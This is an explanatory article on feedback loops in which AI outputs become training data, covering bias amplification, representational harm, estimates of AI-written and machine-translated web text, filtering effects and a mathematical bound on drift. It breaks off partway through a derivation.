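# Feedback loops in which AI outputs become training data: bias, stereotypes and the hardening of categories

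## What the loop is and which parts it has

A data feedback loop occurs when the outputs of a deployed machine-learning model enter a later model's training data. The outputs can be tags on photographs, passages of text, generated pictures, or scores that a bank or a police force acts on. Many describe people, for example by stating what job the woman in a photograph does, whether a comment is abusive, or how likely an applicant is to repay a loan. Researchers worry that a skew in one model's descriptions could grow as it passes into the next. They also worry that a model's guess about a person or group could be treated as a fact once enough datasets contain it.

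### Training data, labels and outputs

In machine learning, a model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples, called training data, instead of following hand-written rules. Each example often pairs an input with a label, the answer the model should learn to give, such as "spam" for an email or "dog" for a photograph. Google's introductory material on machine learning distinguishes two phases, training and inference. In training, the model gradually learns the relation between inputs and labels. In inference, someone applies the trained model to examples without labels, and the result is the model's output. Text and image generators differ somewhat because their training examples are mostly the texts and pictures themselves, but they also use examples to produce new outputs.

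Deployment means putting a trained model to use, for instance by building it into a photo app. Retraining means training a new version on newer data, which developers do because old data become outdated. A generation is one round of training a model, deploying it and collecting data that include its outputs.

Ground truth is the set of labels that a training or testing procedure treats as correct, whether or not anyone has checked them. The largest datasets come from the internet because, as Taori and Hashimoto point out in *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), building them by hand would cost too much. In such a dataset, the ground truth for a picture is often whatever tag appeared beside it when a crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, copied the page.

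### One photograph goes round

Taori and Hashimoto explain the loop with an image tagger. Suppose a company trains one on public photographs and the tags people gave them. A doctor is photographed in scrubs at the hospital and uploads the picture to a photo-sharing site, which offers to tag it. The picture doesn't show whether she is a doctor or a nurse. Most of the women in scrubs in the training photographs were nurses, so the tagger outputs "nurse". She is busy or doesn't notice, and the site publishes the picture with that tag.

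Some months later, the company wants a newer tagger. Its crawler collects the doctor's photograph with its tag, along with many pictures whose owners typed their own tags. Unless someone recorded who or what produced each tag (its provenance), the two kinds of tag look identical in the dataset. The next training run therefore treats "nurse" as the right answer for this photograph. If enough photographs were mistagged in the same way, the new model will be more likely than the old one to tag a woman in scrubs as a nurse, and its users will post those tags too.

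The story depends on the error being systematic. A tagger that mistook doctors for nurses and nurses for doctors equally often would make the dataset noisier without biasing it toward either label. The story also depends on the doctor, the only person along the route who both saw the tag and knew the correct label.

Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) report in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* that researchers have found image taggers systematically applying "nurse" to female doctors. The full loop, in which such labels become training data, is an illustration, but developers have taken the risk seriously for some time. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google researchers began watermarking their translation system's output because they feared the system would end up training on its own translations.

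### Three ways back into the data

The doctor's photograph returned to the training data by the label route, since a human took the picture and a machine supplied the tag. Taori and Hashimoto analyse only this case. They assume that the pictures keep coming from the same source in the same mix, on the reasonable ground that a tagger probably doesn't change what people photograph. Developers also use the label route on purpose. In pseudo-labelling, they have a model label a large set of raw examples because human annotators would be too expensive, and then train on the result.

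In the content route, the AI output itself becomes a training example. Someone publishes a generated picture or article, a crawler copies it, and a later model trains on it. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, cite the case of baby peacocks, where unrealistic AI-generated images came to dominate the image-search results for the real chicks. A crawler that gathered those results would collect mostly misleading examples of what the chicks look like, however carefully the images were captioned.

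The third possibility is that the output changes what people do, and the changed behaviour goes into the record. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast sets off activity that alters the outcome it was meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) starts from his argument and adds modern cases. A video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip, displays it prominently, and so makes a click more likely. A traffic service predicts a clear road, drivers switch to it, and the road fills up. A prediction's influence can therefore make it come true or make it wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) counts product recommendation and medical diagnosis among the uses where such feedback is common, and weather prediction among those where it is rarer.

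The usual theory of learning assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution D. Performative prediction describes this route mathematically with only one change, replacing D with D(θ), the distribution that results when someone deploys the model with parameters θ. In round k of retraining, the deployed model has parameters θₖ and produces data from D(θₖ), and the developers choose θₖ₊₁ as the best fit to those data.

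*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) collects examples with higher stakes than a click. A lender's model rates an applicant as high risk, so the lender charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Speech-recognition products work less well for non-native speakers, so some of them stop using the products, and the recordings available for the next version come increasingly from native speakers. Sometimes the output affects only whose behavior is recorded, not how anyone behaves. A firm learns how good an applicant is only if it hires them, and a police force records crime where it sends patrols.

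### One term for several effects

Wyllie and colleagues group these cases, which other researchers had named and studied separately, under the term "model-induced distribution shift". A distribution shift is a change over time in the statistical make-up of data, and it is model-induced when the behaviour of earlier models caused it.

| Effect | What the model does | What happens to later data | Way back |
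|---|---|---|---|
| Performative prediction (a "fairness feedback loop" where it entrenches discrimination) | Makes predictions | Predictions become outcomes and future labels | Labels, people |
| Model collapse | Generates text or images | Generated items become training inputs | Content |
| Disparity amplification | Works badly for marginalised groups | Members of those groups leave, and the data hold fewer of them | People |

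The top row covers both predictions that somebody copied straight into a dataset and predictions that came true because somebody acted on them. The difference matters when repairing the data. The doctor can correct the tag on her photograph, but checking the borrower's record won't reveal an error, because the borrower really did default on the expensive loan.

A common term is useful because the effects can occur together. For example, a generator produces portraits, a tagger labels them, a developer trains a classifier on the labelled portraits, and the people for whom the classifier works badly stop using it. Wyllie and colleagues describe sampling, annotation and pseudo-labelling as "enablers", practices that carry a model's mistakes into the next dataset but are not shifts themselves. They also caution that "model-induced" might suggest that models do this by themselves, whereas the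 people who own models, publish data, collect data and use the systems have most of the control.

Their oldest example involves no computer. In 1939 the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a US government body, graded the neighbourhoods of Detroit and marked areas as "hazardous" because racial and religious minorities lived there. Banks had probably seen the maps, and told surveyors that they would lend only in highly graded neighbourhoods. Wyllie and colleagues treat the map as a classification model and compare it with census data from 1955 to show the segregation it helped to entrench. The feedback loop is easy to recognise, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the grades from segregation that already existed.

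### What makes it a loop

A model can be biased without a feedback loop, before any of its outputs become training data. If a dataset contains few women doctors, a model trained on it may mislabel them the first time anyone uses it. The model's outputs can even be more skewed than the data, an effect known as bias amplification. Researchers have found it in image classifiers whose gender predictions were more skewed than their training labels.

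Retraining alone doesn't make a loop either. Pagan and colleagues borrow a distinction from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of systems that change over time. A system is closed-loop if its output affects its later inputs, and open-loop if it doesn't. A company that retrains its tagger every year on photographs that only humans have tagged is running an open-loop system, even though the training data accumulate. The loop closes when the new data depend on the old model's output. One test is whether the new dataset would be different if the old model had given different answers, as it would be in the case of the doctor's photograph.

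Pagan and colleagues conclude that feedback loops around machine-learning systems can perpetuate a bias, reinforce it or reduce it. A closed loop does not always make a problem worse, and engineers build feedback into machines to keep them steady.

### Harm without a refusal

Katzman and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm, following Solon Barocas and co-workers. Allocational harm occurs when members of a social group unfairly lose access to an opportunity or resource, such as employment, credit or housing. Representational harm occurs when a system's outputs affect what people believe about a group, and so lower the group's standing in society. The tag on the doctor's photograph fits the second definition. She still has her job and nobody has turned her down for anything, but the tag harms women in medicine generally, including those who never uploaded a picture.

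Katzman and colleagues distinguish four types of representational harm in image tagging. The "nurse" tag stereotypes people, and a tag containing a racial slur demeans them. A system that fails to apply "person" to people wearing hijabs erases them. A system that sorts faces into two genders by appearance reifies gender categories, meaning that it treats a grouping people made as natural and fixed. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) extends the scheme to algorithmic systems in general and adds two harms, alienating a group and denying people the chance to identify themselves. Katzman and colleagues treat that denial as primarily a harm to an individual, though a pattern of such denials can damage a group.

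Accurate tags can also do representational harm. Some taggers tend to tag men by profession and women by appearance. Even if each tag is right, the collection as a whole presents men as workers and women as something to look at. If these tags become training data, a cleaning step that removes wrong labels would leave this pattern in place.

The two kinds of harm are also connected. *Fairness in representation* (Abbasi, Friedler and Scheidegger, 2019) defines stereotyping mathematically and shows how it can lead to allocational harm later in the machine-learning process. We can imagine, for instance, a recruiter who searches for doctors by tag and misses one whose photograph is tagged "nurse".

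### Three questions for the evidence

The loop's effect depends on how many outputs return to the training data. One mistagged photograph among millions makes no measurable difference. Much depends on how much machine-made material gets past developers' filters and how much human material arrives with it. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that models can keep improving where synthetic content is common, provided there is still enough original content of sufficient quality. It also acknowledges that the real path from output to training set is considerably messier than its framework, partly because much material is a mix of human and synthetic content.

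*Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* (Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues, 2023) assumes that bias typically grows when AI outputs return as training data. In its toy model, each round multiplies the bias by an amplification rate β, which is usually above 1. At a constant β of 1.1, ten rounds would multiply the original bias by about 2.6. The constant rate is an assumption, however, and other theoretical results show that the loop can stabilise under some conditions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner prove that repeated retraining settles down if the loss function is well behaved and the data respond only weakly to changes in the model. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites further work in which fresh or accumulated human data stabilise the loop. Even then, the process can settle at a biased point.

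Observing commercial models isn't enough to show whether feedback increases bias. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) reports that many biases seem to increase with each new generation of language models, but successive models also differ in size, training method and choice of data. Controlled experiments can isolate causes better. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), for example, compares restarting every round from the same human-trained model with continuing from the model that the previous round of synthetic data produced. This helps to separate the effect of the data from the effect of changes accumulating in the model.

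Categories could become harder to question even if bias does not grow. The share of women tagged as nurses might stay flat for ten generations while every system in the chain continued to offer "man" and "woman" as the only genders. This kind of hardening depends on whether anyone still has the means to notice a mistake. Wyllie and colleagues trained a chain of classifiers, each on labels from the one before. When they tested each classifier against its predecessor's labels, accuracy was nearly 100 per cent and fairness was nearly perfect, but performance measured against the original data was getting worse. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the limiting case, a "performatively stable" model, which is the best possible fit to the data that its own deployment produces. They compare it to an echo chamber because a better model may exist, but the available data give no reason to look for one.

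Something close to this has happened with Perspective API, a widely used tool that scores text for toxicity. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), the tool systematically over-flags African-American English, LGBTQIA+ content and reclaimed slurs. Researchers have used it to filter training text, label examples for new toxicity classifiers, and evaluate the resulting models. When both the filter and the evaluation wrongly penalise the same dialect, their matching results look like confirmation that the dialect is toxic.

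## How model outputs get into later datasets

Developers take much of the text for training language models from crawls of the public web. Many start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that has copied publicly accessible pages since 2008 and releases a new snapshot roughly once a month. Its crawler copies the pages it finds online, whether a person or a model wrote them. Measuring the amount of AI text in the snapshots is therefore a sensible first step, even though developers filter the snapshots heavily before training.

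### AI-written pages in web crawls

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. They ran each page through Open Pangram, a detector that scores writing from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated), and counted a page as showing signs of AI authorship if it scored at least 0.2. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10 per cent of pages met that threshold.

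Many pages in that snapshot are older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Among pages with a later publication date, the share was 35 per cent. If those pages were typical, the two figures would imply that somewhat over a quarter of the snapshot was newer than ChatGPT. But according to the Pew Research Center's methodology, only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a publication date in their code, and these are not a random subset. The 35 per cent figure therefore comes from at most 1,500 pages. Blog posts and news stories usually have dates and a plumber's home page usually doesn't, so the share among all new pages could be higher or lower.

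Open Pangram also flagged about 1 per cent of pages from 2021 and 2022. Hardly anyone was publishing chatbot text then, and Pangram's commercial detector flagged very few pages from that period, so Pew treats the 1 per cent as mostly misclassified human writing. This error barely affects the trend on .com sites, where the flagged share rose from 1.1 per cent in early 2021 to 9.4 per cent in early 2026. The rise on .gov sites, from 0.4 to 0.8 per cent, is hard to distinguish from detector error, and the later figure represents only about five pages.

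Detectors also miss AI text. Suppose a detector catches a share s of AI pages and wrongly flags a share f of human pages. If the true share of AI pages is p, the share q that it flags is

q = s·p + f·(1 − p), which gives p = (q − f) / (s − f).

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) put Open Pangram's sensitivity, s, at about 0.725 on fully AI-generated English test texts. With a false-positive rate, f, of 0.01 and Pew's q of 0.10, p is about 12.6 per cent. The correction is rough because the two teams set the detector's cut-off differently, but it suggests that Pew's 10 per cent is more likely to be too low than too high.

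Visokay and colleagues' own estimate is much higher. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots and used a statistical model to correct for both kinds of error. They estimate that about 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 22.9 to 24.4. For English-only pages the figure was 32.8 per cent, more than three times Pew's figure for the month before, even though both teams used the same archive and the same detector.

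Part of the gap comes from which pages each study counted. Visokay and colleagues dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, such as login screens and menus, which left 58 per cent of the captured pages. Pew describes no such cut-off. If none of the dropped pages contained AI text, including them would lower the English figure to about 19 per cent. Visokay and colleagues also let the detector flag pages more readily than Pew did. It wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of English-only pages from before 2022, compared with about 1 per cent in Pew's samples. They then adjusted their estimate upward for the AI pages that the detector missed. They don't work out how much each choice contributes, and their narrow credible interval doesn't capture all the uncertainty.

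The work is most convincing in how it handles false positives. The researchers assumed that every flag on a page crawled before January 2022 was a mistake, then tested this by running a newer commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of those pages. Open Pangram had flagged 1,593 of them. Pangram 4 flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593.

Misses are harder to measure because there is no labelled collection of real web pages that AI wrote, so the team had to use test collections instead. Their only non-English collection contained texts from 2023-era models, and Open Pangram caught only 36.3 per cent of its AI texts. More than half of the non-English pages in their sample are in languages that the collection didn't cover. Their estimate that 17.0 per cent of pages without any English contain AI text comes from scaling up a small number of flags almost threefold, and it is much less certain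 than the English estimate.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, studied new pages instead of everything in a crawl, sampling them by the month the Internet Archive, another nonprofit web archive, first saved them, from August 2022 to May 2025. They kept English pages with at least one paragraph of 100 words and scored that paragraph with Pangram v3, an AI-text detector. By mid-2025 the detector classified roughly 35 per cent of newly published sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from about zero before ChatGPT.

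| Estimate | Pages counted | Corrected for detector error? | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages in the July 2026 snapshot | No | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Those with a date after ChatGPT's release | No | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages new to the archive by mid-2025 | No | about 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages with enough text, August 2026 | Yes | about 24% |
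| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages with enough text, August 2026 | Yes | 32.8% |

Pew describes its 35 per cent as broadly in line with the figure from Dolezal and colleagues, but the match is less reassuring than it looks because the two figures cover different periods. Dolezal and colleagues' figure is for pages that were new in mid-2025, whereas Pew's covers all pages dated since late 2022, including those from early 2023, when AI text was still rare.

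It is clearer that the share of pages with AI text is growing than how large that share is. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since. They also mention the firm Graphite, which found that the AI share of newly published English articles stayed about flat from early 2025 to early 2026. A flat share of new articles can still raise the share in the whole crawl as new pages accumulate, but it doesn't easily explain why the rise sped up. Graphite counted only articles, so product pages and business sites may account for some of the difference.

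The amount of AI text a developer collects depends on which sites they sample. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many well-linked sites link to them. AI text appeared on 11.6 per cent of pages in the best-connected tier, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5 per cent in the least connected, which consists of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The two least connected tiers hold about 70 per cent of the pages and account for almost 80 per cent of the growth. A developer who samples pages evenly will therefore collect mostly from the part of the web where AI text is most common. The figures exclude social media posts, pages behind logins and sites that block crawlers.

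### What the new pages are like

Dolezal and colleagues also tested six common fears about AI text. For each of 33 monthly samples, they computed a statistic such as the rate of false claims, then checked whether it correlated with the share of AI text. They found support for two of the fears. Months with more AI text had pages that were more similar in meaning (a correlation of 0.47) and more positive in tone (0.56). The average similarity score between two AI pages was 0.070, compared with 0.053 for other pages.

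They found no significant evidence for the other four: that a higher AI share came with more false claims, fewer outbound links, more padded text or a more uniform writing style. In their survey of US adults, however, 75 per cent agreed that they were running into more false information as AI content spread, and 83 per cent that individual writing styles were disappearing.

These null results are weak evidence that the effects don't exist. With 33 monthly points, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant, and the correlation for style was 0.24 in the feared direction. The style measure was also crude, since it compared which three-letter sequences two pages shared. A more serious gap for studying bias is that none of the six tests measures how pages describe groups of people, such as whether they call every nurse "she".

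### Translations published as original text

Free machine translation has been online since 1997, so machine-translated pages were entering crawls long before today's chatbots existed. A site owner runs an English article through a translator and publishes the result in a dozen languages, usually without saying how it was made. A crawler then collects the Swahili version in the same way as any other page in Swahili.

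In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) looked for machine-translated pages by counting how many languages each sentence appeared in. They started from pairs of matching sentences that other researchers had extracted from Common Crawl snapshots of 2017 to 2020. They then merged pairs that shared a sentence, so if an English sentence matched one sentence in Spanish and another in Portuguese, all three went into one group. This produced 6.4 billion distinct sentences in 90 languages, and 57.1 per cent of those sentences belonged to groups of three or more languages.

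The 57.1 per cent is a share of translated sentences, because the collection includes only sentences with at least one translation. People sometimes misread it as a share of the web. In the underlying crawls, 9.4 per cent of English sentences and 17.5 per cent of French ones had a translation. Small languages depend much more on mass translation. In the ten languages with the least text, a sentence and its translations covered 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 in the ten with the most.

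Thompson and colleagues inferred that machines had done the translating because quality was lower for sentences that appeared in more languages. On an automatic quality scale, sentences in two languages averaged 74.5 and sentences in eight or more averaged 68.3. The inference is reasonable, but their method probably overstates the amount of machine translation somewhat, because Common Crawl finds pages by following links, and pages often link to their own translations. The tool that matched the sentences also tends to score machine translations above human ones.

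The choice of what to translate matters as much as the errors. Professional linguists sorted 10,000 of the English sentences by topic. "Conversation and opinion" made up 22.5 per cent of the sentences that appeared in two languages and 40.1 per cent of those in eight or more. The researchers traced a sample of 100 such sentences, and most came from low-effort articles, probably written in English to earn advertising money, on subjects such as how to be taken seriously at work and tips for new boat owners. A model that learns a small language from these pages picks up assumptions about work, family and success from the English articles rather than from the language's speakers.

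Translation also helps AI text escape detection. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that when GPT-4.1 translated English articles, a detector scored the translations 0.13 lower for AI likelihood, on average, than the originals. An article written by one model can therefore score as more human after another model translates it.

### Yiddish, Swahili and Greenlandic

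A few automatically generated websites can make up a large part of what a crawler finds in a small language, which has far less human writing online than English does.

Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *MameLoshnLM*, audited the Yiddish part of mC4, a widely used training corpus that draws on Common Crawl and covers 101 languages. They searched URLs for signs that the Yiddish page was one of many automatic translations of the same site, ran a second language-identification program over the corpus, and checked hundreds of domains and sample pages by hand. Only 42.2 per cent of the roughly 144,000 documents were genuine Yiddish from sources they could validate. At least 29.8 per cent appeared to be machine-translated, and another 21.9 per cent were Hebrew mislabelled as Yiddish.

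Yiddish has about a million speakers and, unlike many languages, a large printed literature, so the team could build a replacement corpus. It has 915 million words, most of them from digitised books. When they trained Llama 3.1 further on this corpus, it wrote more natural Yiddish than general multilingual models, whose Yiddish was often too close to German. This is consistent with the idea that translated pages had distorted the general models, but it can't prove it, because the new corpus was also bigger and more literary.

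For some languages, Wikipedia is one of the few public sources of text. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) includes an audit of 889 Wikipedia articles in many languages, which flags articles that an editor created with Wikipedia's Content Translation tool or that bots created or mostly maintained. The audit flagged 13.3 per cent of articles overall, and 7 per cent or less in most European editions. In Swahili, it flagged 44 of 106 articles, or 41.5 per cent. These articles covered a chosen list of concepts and were not a random sample of the Swahili edition, and editors may have thoroughly corrected some of the translations. Even so, it is risky for a developer to treat the Swahili Wikipedia as a sample of how Swahili speakers write.

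The Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia had almost nobody to correct machine-generated text. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed over two decades. In September 2025 the Wikimedia Language Committee, which oversees the opening and closing of language editions, accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic one. The committee explained in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* that most articles were short or unintelligible, and that machine-generated text, at first from experimental translators and later from tools such as Google Translate, was often nonsense that could misrepresent the language. The only active administrator had been finding and deleting this nonsense.

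The committee's decision documents only that machine text was added to Wikipedia. People who tell this story usually say that translation systems then train on the nonsense and produce more of it, which is plausible because developers of multilingual models routinely use Wikipedia.

Larger Wikipedia editions have more editors to keep out poor AI-generated text. The news site 404 Media reported that Wikipedia editors, after finding that AI translations had introduced errors, restricted several contributors who were paid to produce them (quoted in Holwerda, 2026, *"AI" translations are ruining Wikipedia*). Since March 2026, English Wikipedia has also prohibited editors from using language models to write or rewrite articles, though it still allows machine translation from other editions.

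### Captions, tags and hired annotators

All the prevalence figures above are for fairly long texts. Open Pangram needs at least 50 words, and a tag such as "nurse" has no style for a detector to recognise, so a detector can't make up for missing provenance records.

In image datasets, the text that comes with a picture is often a description for blind people who use screen readers. A site's software may have written it, as with the tag on the doctor's photograph. Developers also replace human captions with model-written ones, because many human captions are short or irrelevant. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI trained its image generator DALL·E 3 with 95 per cent model-written captions. If a captioning model tends to guess people's jobs or gender, it can repeat the same kinds of guesses across a whole dataset, whereas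 human captioners would at least have disagreed with each other.

Developers also pay people online by the task to write and label examples. A worker can finish sooner by pasting the task into a chatbot. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform to summarise research abstracts. From keystroke records and a text classifier, they estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of the workers had used a language model. The experiment was small, and people may be especially tempted to use a chatbot for summarising, so the rate for labelling work may be quite different.

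Chatbot use by paid workers is worse than chatbot text in an ordinary web crawl in one respect, because the developer has paid for human judgment and will record the answers as human. If the question is whether a comment is abusive, a chatbot's opinion will appear in the dataset as a person's. Developers often check labels by giving the same item to several workers and trusting the label if they agree. This doesn't help much here, because workers who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree whether or not it is right.

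### Data that developers generate on purpose

Some developers generate training data because human data are scarce. *TopXGen* (2025) is a method for improving translation into languages with little text. A language model writes paragraphs in those languages on topics from a list of 67,573 taken from Wikipedia, and a translator turns the sentences into English to make matching pairs for training. The published dataset has 1.05 million sentences in ten languages, including Hausa, Igbo, Somali and Swahili. Its creators removed paragraphs that shared a run of ten words with the main translation test, so that the system wouldn't be tested on sentences it had seen in training.

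Deliberate generation has an advantage over accidental contamination because the developer knows which items a model made and can leave them out of later datasets. This works only while the text carries a record of its origin. Once someone copies generated Hausa or Igbo sentences to another site without that record, they look like any other web text in those languages.

Synthetic material can also distort the tests used to evaluate models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports an experiment in Greek in which researchers trained a model on worked solutions that a commercial model had written. To test its mathematics, they used the same family of commercial models to translate an English test into Greek, and kept 250 questions with human translations as a check. On the human translations, the original model scored 95.6 per cent and the further-trained model 93.6. On the machine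 translations, the original scored 90.7 and the further-trained model 95.3. The training had made the model better at the commercial system's Greek, and the machine-translated test made this look like an improvement in mathematics.

Searching the training data for leaked questions would have missed the problem, because the questions were new and only their style was familiar. The human-translated questions revealed it. Yiddish has no equivalent set of human-translated questions for general language understanding, and Katz and colleagues had to include machine-translated tasks in their benchmark because no native ones existed.

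### Filters between the crawl and the dataset

Before training, developers filter crawled text to remove duplicates, text that appears to be low-quality, and pages that contain words on a blocklist. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) applied several of these filters to every non-English edition of Wikipedia.

The simplest kind of deduplication removes documents with exactly the same text. In the Yorùbá edition it removed almost 60 per cent of 33,819 documents, many of which consisted of a single word meaning "reference". Near-duplicates need a softer test. If A and B are the sets of short text fragments in two documents, their Jaccard similarity is

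J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of fragments they have in common divided by the number that occur in either. An algorithm called MinHash estimates this quickly for millions of documents. Tatariya and colleagues dropped articles that scored above 0.85 against another article, which affected 28.33 per cent of all non-English Wikipedia articles. The Cebuano edition, in a language of the Philippines, lost 80 per cent of its 6.1 million. Many of the affected editions are ones where bots wrote most of the articles, often by filling in a template with the name and population of each town.

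Deduplication works well on templates because they repeat the same wording, but chatbots reword. In the study of American newspapers, the detector labelled 3.1 per cent of exact duplicates as AI-generated, compared with 14.3 per cent of articles that repeated another's meaning but not its exact wording. A filter that looks for matching words will miss many of these reworded articles.

Quality filters have a different weakness because they depend on a standard of quality. Some use simple rules, such as dropping pages that contain computer code or legal boilerplate. Others are classifiers trained to prefer text that resembles a trusted collection, typically Wikipedia. This is sensible in English, but in a language whose Wikipedia is mostly bot-made or translated, the classifier may learn to prefer that kind of text.

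Some scores favour machine output. Thompson and colleagues found that sentences that appeared in the most languages were also the easiest for a language model to predict, so a filter that keeps predictable text would tend to keep them. The matching tool they used rated machine translations about 3 percentage points closer to the source than human translations in most language pairs, so a developer who used that score to select good translations would favour machine ones.

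A developer could instead run an AI detector over the crawl and discard whatever it flags. A rough calculation from Visokay and colleagues' error rates suggests that this would cut the AI share of English-only pages from about 33 to 12 per cent, but would also remove 4.5 per cent of the human-written ones. Among pages without English, the AI share would fall only from 17 to about 12 per cent, because the detector misses most of the AI text. The filter would do the most harm to pages that mix English with another language. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 28.5 per cent of these in crawls from before 2022, so more than a quarter of the human-written ones would be lost. The errors cluster on particular sites, which suggests that page templates trigger many of them.

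Language identification can do similar damage. Tatariya and colleagues tried to remove stray English text with a language-identification model, but it misclassified and over-filtered some creoles and pidgins, including Naija (Nigerian Pidgin), so they dropped it. Models trained on the filtered editions still mostly matched or beat models trained on the raw ones, with the largest gains in the lower-quality editions.

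The clearest evidence about social groups is older and concerns blocklists. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied C4, an English training corpus whose makers had dropped every page containing a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. Using a statistical model to estimate each page's dialect, they found that the blocklist had removed 42 per cent of pages in African-American English and 32 per cent in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 per cent in White-aligned English. It was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned gay, lesbian or bisexual people. Perspective API over-flags much the same kinds of text, so replacing the blocklist with a learned toxicity score doesn't necessarily fix this. Text from a chatbot that avoids swearing and writes standard English passes both filters easily, so the chatbot's descriptions of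 these groups can stay in the dataset while much of what the groups wrote about themselves is removed.

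## When a model's labels become the next model's labels

Once machine-made labels get past the filters and into a training set, how far the bias drifts depends mainly on how many human labels arrive with them and how closely each model reproduces the mix of labels it learned from. Taori and Hashimoto described this process mathematically, proved a limit on the drift under certain conditions, and ran the feedback loop on three tasks. Their experiments date from 2022 and 2023 and used models that were small even then, so they are early evidence about the mechanism and don't measure how current systems behave.

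### The data feedback model

Developers train a first model on n₀ human-labelled pictures and release it. Before each new round of training, they receive m new pictures labelled by people and k labelled by the current model. They add both to the old data and train a new model on all of it. After t rounds, the training set holds nₜ = n₀ + t(m + k) pictures. Throughout, the pictures come from the same source, people label them in the same way, and only one model is in use at a time.

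To follow a bias through the rounds, Taori and Hashimoto choose a bias statistic φ(x, y), a number computed from a picture x and its label y and then averaged over many pictures. For the photographs of women in scrubs, φ could be 1 when the label is "nurse" and 0 otherwise, so that the average is the share of nurses. Bias amplification in round t is the gap between this average under the original human labelling and under the predictions of the current model fₜ:

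| E[φ(x, y)] − E[φ(x, fₜ(x))] |.

Because the measure uses an absolute value, a fall counts the same as a rise. "Amplification" here means any drift away from the human data, including drift most people would welcome.

### A thousand photographs

Taori and Hashimoto use the example of photographs of women in healthcare that don't show whether the women are doctors or nurses. Suppose there are 1,000 of these, two thirds of them labelled "nurse", and each round adds 100 photographs labelled by people and 400 labelled by the model.

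A model that always picks the likelier label will tag all 400 as nurses. The human labels add about 67 more. After one round, 1,133 of the 1,500 labels are "nurse", or 75.6 per cent. After five rounds, 3,000 of the 3,500 are, or 85.7 per cent. Each round adds about 467 "nurse" labels in 500, so the share rises towards a limit of 93.3 per cent. The remaining 6.7 per cent are doctors whom people keep labelling correctly.

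Suppose instead that the model draws each label at random, in proportion to the labels it was trained on. It tags about 267 of the 400 photographs "nurse" and 133 "doctor", so the expected share of "nurse" labels stays at two thirds. In a single run, chance would typically move that share by about 0.7 percentage points in the first round, with no tendency to rise or fall.

The sampling model is less accurate, however. Always answering "nurse" is right for 67 per cent of the photographs, while a random label has a probability of (2/3)² + (1/3)², or 56 per cent, of being right. A developer who compares the two models on accuracy alone will therefore choose the one that distorts the dataset. Sampling keeps the total right but does little for an individual doctor, since it still calls her a nurse two times in three.

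### Consistent calibration and the bound

A training method is consistently calibrated, with error δ, if its models reproduce the bias statistic of their training data to within δ on average, no matter how the same pictures are labelled. If the training labels are 67 per cent "nurse", the model's labels must be within δ of 67 per cent "nurse" on average, and if they are 90 per cent "nurse", within δ of 90 per cent.

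Taori and Hashimoto used the term "consistent calibration" in their 2022 preprint and replaced it with "uniform faithfulness" in the published version. The change probably avoids some confusion, because calibration usually means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A tagger that is 67 per cent confident in "nurse" for every photograph is perfectly calibrated in the usual sense, but if it outputs "nurse" every time, its consistent calibration error is 33 points. A method with no consistent calibration error would still preserve a bias in the human data indefinitely, so consistent calibration isn't a measure of fairness.

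The main theorem requires that δ doesn't grow as the dataset gets larger. Under that condition, the expected bias amplification never exceeds

((m + k) / m) · δ,

no matter how many rounds the loop runs.

The proof is short. Let bₜ be the gap between the bias statistic in round t's training data and in the original human data. The old data carry the gap bₜ₋₁. The model trained on them can be off by a further δ, so its k labels carry a gap of at most bₜ₋₁ + δ. The m human labels carry no gap. Averaging over all nₜ examples gives

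bₜ ≤ (1 − m/nₜ) · bₜ₋₁ + (k/nₜ) · δ.

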